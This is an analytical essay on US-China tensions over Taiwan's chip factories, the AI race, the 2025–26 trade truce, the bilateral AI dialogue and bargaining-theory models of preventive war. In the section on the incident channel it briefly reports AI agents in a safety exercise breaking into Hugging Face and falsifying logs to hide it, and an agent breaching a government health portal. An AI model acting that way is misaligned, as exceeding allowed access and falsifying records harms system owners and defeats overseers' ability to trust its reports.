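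Bloomberg's model combines the effects of missing chips, lost trade and financial panic. Industries that use chips directly, such as electronics, cars and machinery, account for about 5.3 percent of world output, which happens to equal the estimated loss from a blockade. Bloomberg assumes that their production falls in line with the supply of chips, since a missing chip stops a production line. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of the less advanced ones, so in the blockade scenario the output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 percent and that of cars by 30 percent. This implies a direct loss of 1.6 to 3.2 percent of world output. The rest of the blockade's 5.3 percent loss comes from suppliers that lose orders, tariffs of 50 percent between the United States and China, and falling markets. The war scenario adds disrupted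 shipping, an end to all US-China trade, and a ban by China on exporting its older chips.

Some of these assumptions make the cost look too high. Manufacturers would save scarce chips for their most valuable products. Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks, but they might be larger than it thinks, since McKinsey found that many large American technology companies could keep going for several months. For simplicity, both Bloomberg scenarios also last a full year, although its analysts think a blockade would end much sooner and a war might last a few months.

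Other assumptions make the cost look too low. Bloomberg leaves out a Chinese ban on exporting magnets and critical minerals, which would almost certainly accompany a war, and it may understate how far AI stocks would fall. It also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the American or Chinese homeland, so its estimate covers only a limited war.

The two estimates differ so much that neither deserves much confidence as a precise figure. McKinsey estimates a larger American loss from missing chips alone than Bloomberg does from an entire war, and McKinsey's assumptions are not public. But in both estimates, China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States would. Given their assumptions, these models can show roughly how much damage a crisis would do and who would suffer most, but not how likely a crisis is or how much damage Chinese leaders would accept. Bloomberg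 considers a blockade or war unlikely and a further rise in tensions the most likely outcome, which would reduce world output by 0.2 percent.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and elsewhere have argued that these costs protect the island. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in 2021, as King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* recounts. She argued that an invasion would be so disastrous for the world economy that other countries would have to defend Taiwan. A second argument is that China would not risk losing the factories because it needs them too. In *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, published in The Columbian, Bloomberg similarly concluded from its earlier $10 trillion estimate that the high cost to everyone creates a strong incentive to avoid a crisis.

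It is difficult to tell whether the shield works. China did not invade in the decades before Taiwan made advanced chips either, so the peace since then is weak evidence that it does. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a government may seize territory at great cost to its own economy. Mickle reports that American chip executives had doubted Xi would do the same, and that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, cited the invasion to try to change their minds. The Arizona factories could weaken the shield by giving Washington less reason to defend Taiwan.

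### How an AI race could reverse the shield

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have changed Beijing's incentives. When both countries could buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would have cut off both. Now Chinese companies have trouble getting those chips, while American companies depend on them for their lead. Stopping production in Taiwan would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to both achieve unification and level the AI race. They would also have a reason to act sooner, because an attack would do less harm to American AI once factories in Arizona could meet more of the demand.

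Benard, a finance executive, argues in The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) that the mere prospect of China controlling or disrupting Taiwan's chip factories would upset the balance of technological power, even if China got no chips from them.

The reversal is possible in principle, but Beijing would have to believe several things at once:

1. Advanced AI will decide the balance of power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work.
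2. The United States is about to pull away for good. The gap in models is still measured in months, and China can try to close it with distillation, better algorithms and its own chips.
3. Cutting off new chips would slow the United States enough. Chips already in American data centers would keep running. An industry expert made this point on the podcast ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, saying that cloud companies would be left with the chips they already had. A blockade would therefore leave the existing American advantage in compute intact. China would have to catch up using its own factories, during a war in which Bloomberg expects its industry to be 30 percent short of chips.
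4. China could bear the cost. Bloomberg's estimates of 8.9 percent of output for a blockade and 11 percent for a war are far worse than any recession in China since the 1970s. A failed invasion could also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.
5. Washington would back down, or China could win if it did not. This is the hardest one to believe in the circumstances that the argument describes, because a US government that thought chips would decide the century would have more reason to fight for them.

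The argument also depends on timing, and is strongest if Beijing expects a decisive American breakthrough in perhaps two to five years. If the breakthrough were only a few months away, the United States could probably reach it with the chips it had, and a blockade would come too late. China would have no need to fight over a breakthrough 15 years away, because it could expect to make good chips of its own by then. Two to five years is in line with what several heads of American AI companies predict, so the danger is plausible, but nothing public shows that Xi agrees with them.

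### RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a crisis might begin. In the last of its eight possible futures, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", Beijing sees the growing American lead in AI as a military threat. American chip restrictions are also hurting China's economy, and its leaders fear losing control at home and falling behind permanently. They decide on radical action, perhaps a much stronger effort to control Taiwan that includes threats of force. The report compares their motives to Japan's before it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

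RAND calls the resulting action preemptive, but it would mostly be preventive, since China would be acting out of fear of future weakness. Pavel and colleagues cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as further cases of states taking risks to stop a rival's technology. Neither target had nuclear weapons, which makes both cases poor guides to an attack on American interests. RAND notes that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, and that both might restrain it.

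Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and they chose extreme outcomes over likely ones, so the scenario is not a forecast. They sorted futures by whether AGI development was centralized and by who came out ahead, with a separate category for development being halted. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" covers the case where development is centralized and then halted, so its inclusion is very little evidence of how probable it is. They revised the scenarios after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and acknowledge that these experts may have overlooked nontechnical factors. A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent and which assumptions it needs. The essential assumption here is that Beijing believes an American lead would be irreversible.

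### Pressure short of war

China might not have to invade or stop all shipping. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, credits Freymann with the idea that Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist. Bloomberg also thinks a blockade might start with customs inspections by the coast guard. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks that if China feared a crippling American cyberattack, its most obvious preemptive move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC.

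A move like this would fit the search for leverage that analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group predicted in Foreign Affairs. To gain leverage rather than destroy the American lead, China could let most ships through, delay a few, and offer to end the delays if Washington relaxed its export controls. This would cost much less than a full blockade and would not require a firm belief about AGI, so it is a more plausible response to falling behind. It could still escalate if the United States sent warships to escort merchant ships.

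Freymann treats AI, nuclear deterrence and dependence on chips as one system in which each part affects the others. He covers AI's effects on cyber operations, intelligence, the detection of hidden forces, missile defense and military command, and argues that AI creates both new ways to deter a rival and new threats to stability. A customs dispute shows why studying the parts separately might be a mistake. Shared dependence on chips and nuclear weapons on both sides would each give the two governments a reason to settle. But if Beijing also feared that American AI would soon be able to find its missiles or disable its command systems, it might be less willing to wait. The framework helps to identify these connections but does not establish how strong they are.

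### Older motives and fragile factories

Every Chinese leader since Mao has sought unification with Taiwan, so Beijing's ambitions there are much older than AI. American officers also worried about an attack before the current AI race began. Mickle recounts that Admiral Philip Davidson told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat could materialize within six years. His testimony came more than a year before the October 2022 chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. Bloomberg thinks the most likely trigger for a war is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most and present AI only as an additional incentive.

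China would also gain little by seizing the factories. Bloomberg warns that missiles, cyberattacks and power cuts could shut them down, and that engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Even intact factories would depend on foreign suppliers. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that TSMC would come to a standstill if Western governments cut off its supply of machines, software, chemicals and maintenance.

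Ferguson doubts that the West would carry out its threats. He thinks the factories are too valuable to the United States for it to destroy them, and that the Dutch company ASML might not enforce American sanctions while transatlantic relations are so poor. His point about ASML is reasonable, but the one about destruction is weaker, because the factories would no longer give the United States an advantage once China controlled them.

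The fragility of the factories is a good argument against invading Taiwan to get its chips, but it would make it easier to deny those chips to the United States by attacking.

AI may be more dangerous as an aggravating factor in a crisis than as a motive for war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI now, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because both rivals have nuclear weapons. They would expect states to take more risks if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. But they also argue that an AI race makes any crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A collision between patrol boats, for example, would have nothing to do with AI, but each government might find it harder to back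 down if it thought the future of its AI industry was at stake.

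## The trade truce and the talks on AI since 2025

Whether a collision in the Taiwan Strait led to war would depend partly on how well Washington and Beijing were getting along at the time. They have kept a trade truce since May 2025, with one serious interruption that autumn, and have had a formal dialogue on AI since September 2026. Both arrangements are limited. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, unless the two governments renew it. The dialogue's main reported result is an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, and neither government seems to have published the agreement's text.

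### From Geneva to Busan

The truce began in Geneva in May 2025, when both governments cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States from 145 percent to 30 percent and China from 125 percent to 10 percent. China also promised to suspend the other penalties it had introduced since early April. The negotiators did not settle how quickly China would license rare-earth exports, and within weeks each side accused the other of breaking the deal. The two governments restored the deal in London in June and in August extended it to November 10.

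The export-control fight of that autumn nearly ended the truce. At Busan on October 30, Trump and Xi suspended most of the new measures for a year, but the older American chip controls and China's April licensing rules stayed in force. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump's emergency tariffs were illegal, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), a German market report. The ruling removed tariffs that Trump had been using as leverage, but neither government abandoned the deal.

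### The three summits of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. China promised to buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, in addition to soybeans. It also approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and said it would address American concerns about rare-earth shortages. The leaders adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which seems to mean good relations in general rather than the absence of reasons to attack first. They did not change the truce's expiry date of November 10.

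When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended the truce by only two months. Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing had hoped for longer still, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Bessent said he wanted to see whether a bigger deal was possible, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The extension postponed the main questions, which *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists as tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions.

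The two governments also announced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly products such as farm goods and toys. But the Board of Trade still had to discuss the cuts and try to reach an agreement on them, according to *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, produced even less on trade. Trump and Xi promised an action plan for their new relationship but did not extend the truce again. A week later, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods to replace those it had lost in court. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* reports that the rate is within a limit the leaders had agreed but could rise to 40 percent if the truce fails. China reserved the right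 to respond but did not retaliate.

As of early December, the two governments were still negotiating what happens after January 10, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami that month. If the truce lapsed, China's October 2025 rare-earth controls would return, along with an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees and sanctions on some American companies.

American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ mainly in what they leave out. At the Beijing summit, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention the island, as Commersant notes. In Washington, Xi urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*. Doing so would go further than the official American position of not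 supporting independence.

The Chinese account of Shenzhen, by contrast, did not mention the truce, farm purchases, rare earths or chip controls, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Each government tends to leave out what the other wants most from it, which suggests that the disputes are as far from settlement as they were in 2025.

### Bremmer's balance of leverage

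Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in September 2026 that the calm rests on a balance of coercive leverage. Each government can do the other serious economic harm but expects retaliation in kind, so both hold back. Bremmer expected this balance to last for years and thought AI was the factor most likely to upset it.

A truce of this kind can hold without trust or a settlement of any dispute, as long as neither side can escape the other's threats. A large enough advance in AI could let one country escape those threats, or give it a new means of coercion that the other could not match.

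Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. Both governments backed down in 2025 when the costs became clear, and Chinese experts describe the truce much as Bremmer does. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University professor and former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said Beijing could accept a two-month extension because the United States would not become independent of Chinese rare earths in that time. He expected the Americans to come back and ask for magnets. American dependence may soon become more awkward, because from January 1, 2027, US defense contractors can no longer buy Chinese-made magnets.

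The prediction that the balance will last for years also looks reasonable, given how slowly magnet production is growing outside China. American leverage may weaken sooner than China's. Estimates of how long Western chokepoints would take to lose half their force range from five to ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has long been skeptical of arms control.

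There are other explanations for the calm besides leverage, and they suggest it will end sooner. Dan Wang, a China analyst at Bremmer's firm, said in The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) that Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027. Trump's party lost badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which voters complained most about the cost of living, so he has reason to avoid a trade war that would raise prices. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. If he is right, the truce could be at risk when he leaves office in January 2029. All of these incentives currently favor calm, so we can't tell from the truce's survival so far which of them matters most.

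### AI disputes during the truce

AI and related technologies have caused considerable friction since Geneva. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported robots. Two weeks after Busan, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. In December, US regulators barred new models of foreign-made drones, which mainly hurt the Chinese company DJI. The accusations of distillation followed in 2026.

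In November 2026, the most eventful month, Washington restricted chip rentals three days before the Shenzhen summit, Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job over a spying scandal, and an American jury convicted Huawei of stealing trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said the chip rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But it then kept its minerals ban on hold.

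None of these disputes interrupted the truce. The one serious interruption, in autumn 2025, began with an American rule about the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That dispute was over technology but had nothing to do with a new AI system. It was also easy to reverse because a government can quickly suspend its own rule, but it has no such power over a rival's breakthrough in AI.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of how the two governments react to an AI breakthrough. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. American companies therefore had a hacking tool that China could not match for a few months.

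Relations did not visibly suffer and may have improved. The Beijing summit went ahead five weeks later, where the leaders agreed to hold talks on AI. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that rapid advances in AI had made both countries more concerned about misuse. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as a response to the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions over them.

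The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Mythos helped bring about the dialogue. Chinese commentators argued instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

Mythos was also a fairly mild test. The best Chinese models were only months behind on cyber skills, so Beijing could expect to have something similar before long. A US lead that Beijing expected to be permanent might have had a very different effect.

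### How much the calm can prove

The truce was 18 months old in November 2026, but its longest stretch without a serious breakdown was the 13 months since Busan. That is weak evidence that it will last. If the truce had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each month, it would survive 13 months about half the time, but four years less than a tenth of the time. If the monthly risk were only 1 percent, it would survive 13 months 88 percent of the time. The 13 months of calm are therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

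The real risk also varies over time. It probably rises around expiry dates and after large surprises, and the truce has had few of either.

The two governments kept the truce through a court ruling, a new chip rule and an espionage scandal, which shows that they can absorb shocks of that size. A year earlier, similar shocks might have set off another round of retaliation. But neither government seems to have believed yet that the other was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so this experience doesn't show how either would react if it did.

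### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks. China's foreign ministry announced in May 2026 that the two leaders had agreed to it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, held the first session in September. Their remit is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

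Both sides confirm these basic terms, but the Chinese account puts more weight on keeping AI under human control and preventing its misuse. The White House describes a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, in a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

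Trump told reporters after the September summit that he would not slow American AI down or open it up to China, because the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two. The measured lead is closer to four to eight months. A president who overestimates the country's lead will probably see less need for cooperation.

Neither government has said publicly what would trigger a message. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent acting on its own and breaking into American or Chinese websites or online systems. In a similar case during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chan expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as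 an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Most of the arrangements the two governments would need to alert each other to serious AI incidents are missing. Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report such incidents, so that it knows what to pass on. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and probably assign technical staff. As of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yang (2026), in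 *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and He.

The drawback of relying on the two chief trade negotiators is that, if the truce collapsed, they would be directly involved in the dispute just when a reliable channel mattered most.

Expectations for the November round were modest. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, thought the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

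The main reported result was about military AI. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's more general version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government appears to have released an account of a separate session of the dialogue or indicated that they have agreed on a threshold for alerts.

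If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds because a computer recommends it is "involved", and a cyberattack might not count as a "major" operation. Neither side can check what the other's command systems do.

### Confidence-building and its critics

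These gaps look less serious if the aim is to prevent misunderstandings rather than to limit AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no enforcement or verification, so she thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control. She looks to the measures that Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War for guidance, but warns that the politics and the technology are different now.

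The best-known of those measures is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A closer match for the AI channel is their 1971 agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Neither government wanted the other to mistake an accident for the start of a war. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and their navies met every year to review complaints.

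An AI accident would be harder to report than a nuclear one. A government knows when one of its warheads has exploded, but it may take weeks to learn that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign network. Reporting the break-in could reveal what the country's AI can do and expose the company to lawsuits. The other government might also doubt the report, because a state that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could blame a runaway agent, and there might be no quick way to tell the difference.

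Yang adds that only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under a chain of command, while AI spreads through companies and their customers. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover only part of the risk.

The record of US-China hotlines is also discouraging. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a reward for good relations, whereas Washington and Moscow came to value it most when relations were bad. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch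 up, which makes cooperation harder, and that the September results may be near the most the two countries can achieve.

Some critics fear that talks will go too far. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control would harm the United States. They say that China is behind, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up, and that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents.

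The essay argues that verification is close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. Its authors say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part that makes this point. They recommend that Washington move as fast as it can and deny China chips, cloud computing and expertise.

Their worry about verification is serious for any treaty limiting how states use AI, but less convincing for one limiting computing power. Their own plan depends on tracking chips, including those already abroad, and a treaty on compute would need much the same tracking.

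Their argument also has little force against the existing dialogue, which sets no limits. Their example of Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, is a better warning for the dialogue, because it ended up helping some countries' weapons programs. Explaining in detail how American laboratories test for dangerous abilities might likewise teach Chinese developers something about how to produce them. The two governments could avoid most of this risk by discussing incidents first, which they can describe without revealing their methods.

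Even a good communication channel would do little to calm a government that feared remaining permanently behind. Greater openness could worsen that fear if Beijing learned that the American lead was larger than it had thought.

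## Bargaining theory: why an expected shift in power can cause war

A government that fears falling permanently behind could negotiate instead of fighting. Since a war between nuclear powers would be ruinous for both, each should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid one. Bargaining theory, a branch of political science that uses simple mathematical models, explains why rational governments sometimes fail to reach a deal. A coming shift in power can prevent a deal, but only if the shift is large and fast and war would do little damage compared with what the declining state expects to lose from the shift.

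### Fearon's puzzle

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose two states are dividing $100. They can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each state. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, and there are many such splits. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

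Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fight instead of making a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to hide it or lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal.

Two states can reach a deal even when the prize is impossible to divide, as some people think may be true of sovereignty over Taiwan. Robert Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that they could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. A lottery over Taiwan wouldn't work because the loser could refuse to accept the result, which makes this a commitment problem too.

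### Private information and the difficulty of counting AI

If both states in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational governments would disagree like this only if one knew something the other did not. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved, but they had no good way to correct the Russians' estimate. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

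AI seems likely to cause the same kind of disagreement. Governments can't count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what these systems can do are often wrong. They add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is somewhat more optimistic. He thinks governments can roughly estimate how much computing power a rival has, because large data centers are visible and few companies make the chips. They find it harder to tell who controls a data center abroad, what its computers are doing and how efficient the rival's algorithms are.

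Trump's overestimate of the American lead may be an early sign that the two governments disagree about their relative strength. If Beijing believes it has nearly caught up, each government will expect the other to make concessions.

Better information would reduce this problem, but it does not always make war less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. It went to war after it became confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Beijing might likewise be calmer while it is unsure whether American laboratories are close to superintelligence.

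### Why promises fail when power shifts

Fearon argues that preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise that it will be generous later. But no court can enforce that promise, and both governments know that the rising state will be tempted to demand more once it is stronger. War can start this way even if neither side has misjudged the other and neither wants conquest.

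Powell shows when this problem rules out any bargain. The rising state can hand over everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise to leave the declining state only what it could not take by force once it is stronger. It would break any more generous promise. Concessions today can make up for worse terms later if power shifts slowly, but even conceding everything today may not be enough if most of the shift happens at once.

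### A worked example

Suppose two states are dividing a stake worth 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in all. If the declining state went to war now, it would win with probability 0.5, and the winner would keep the whole stake from then on. Win or lose, the declining state would also lose a one-time 0.5 from fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the declining state.

If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most 1 in the first period. After that the rival sets the terms, as in Fearon's model, and offers only as much as the declining state could get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning a later war is q, fighting then would be worth 9q − 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9q − 0.5, which is less than 4.5 if q is below 4/9, or about 0.44.

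The table shows how the choice changes with the assumptions. The cost of war and the chance of winning now are both 0.5 unless a row gives a different figure.

| Situation | Value of attacking now | Highest value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later odds stay at 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Wait |
| Later odds fall to 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | Attack |
| Later odds fall to zero | 4.5 | 1.0 | Attack |
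| Later odds fall to zero, and war costs 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Later odds fall to zero, and an attack now has a 10% chance of success | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Later odds fall to zero, but the state keeps 40% of the stake unless it fights and loses | 4.5 | 4.6 | Wait |

Even a small drop, from 0.5 to just under 0.44, is enough to cause war because the loss lasts for nine periods, while the rival can compensate for it in only one. The same result holds in Fearon's model, which has no final period. There, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much the declining state values the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, the stake is again worth 10 in all, and the threshold is again about 0.44.

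The cost of war also affects the decision, but only when it is very high. If the later odds fall to zero, waiting is worth 1 and war is worth 5 minus its cost, so the state keeps the peace if war costs more than 4, or 40 percent of everything at stake. Below that level, a higher cost does not change the decision, however far the odds fall.

Powell assumes that the rising state can promise more. Under that assumption, if war costs both sides the same, the declining state attacks only if its later odds of winning fall below about 0.33. Even if those odds fall to zero, it keeps the peace when war costs each side more than 2.

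The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over ten periods, by 0.05 each period. If its rival gave it 95 percent of the stake in the first period, 85 percent in the second and ten percentage points less in each later period, the declining state would never do better by attacking. If its chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in a single step, it would attack immediately.

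Powell also derives a rule for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. They fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent of the stake, that chance has to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no drop is large enough. A full nuclear war would destroy far more than half of almost anything the United States and China could fight over.

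### What the numbers would be for AI

Much of the dispute about AI and war is over which numbers to use in this example. People disagree about how far and how fast an AI breakthrough would reduce a rival's chances, how much a war to stop it would cost, and whether the loser of the race would survive as a state.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a very large shift in power, in which the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. A small lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research, and he expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely.

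The speed of the breakthrough also matters in his account. If it took months or years, Beijing would have time to notice and react. A much faster breakthrough might take Beijing by surprise, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

Delaney also gives reasons for doubt. Influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. His 70 percent is one researcher's judgment about a hypothetical future in which the American lead is far larger than it is now, so it is not an estimate of how Beijing sees the current lead.

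American promises of restraint would be hard to believe in that future. Washington has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as a threat to its core interests, Delaney notes, and a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from sanctions or lost allies. One possible solution is to build the promise into the AI, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to create a new system without the same rule. Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit on itself. Beijing would also have to be sure that Washington had no other system without the rule, and nobody yet knows how to prove that.

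More reassuringly, Delaney argues that the United States might not use such an advantage even if it had one, because it could suffer heavy losses in a confrontation it was certain to win. If China still had some working nuclear weapons, or if a conflict would disrupt a booming economy, Washington might prefer to leave China alone.

### Fearon's doubts about his own theory's use

Fearon does not think that AGI would cause the kind of shift that his theory requires. In an essay in the Perry World House collection, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever the attacker's other advantages. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against countries that could easily have defeated it in an earlier age. He sees no likely way for AGI to end an attacker's vulnerability to such retaliation. In his view, getting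 AGI first would therefore not bring a military advantage sudden and large enough to justify a costly race or an attack.

Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk. A government fighting for its survival would probably accept more risk than a rival that only wanted to dominate it. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would be like the state in the table that keeps 40 percent of the stake, and it would have good reason to wait.

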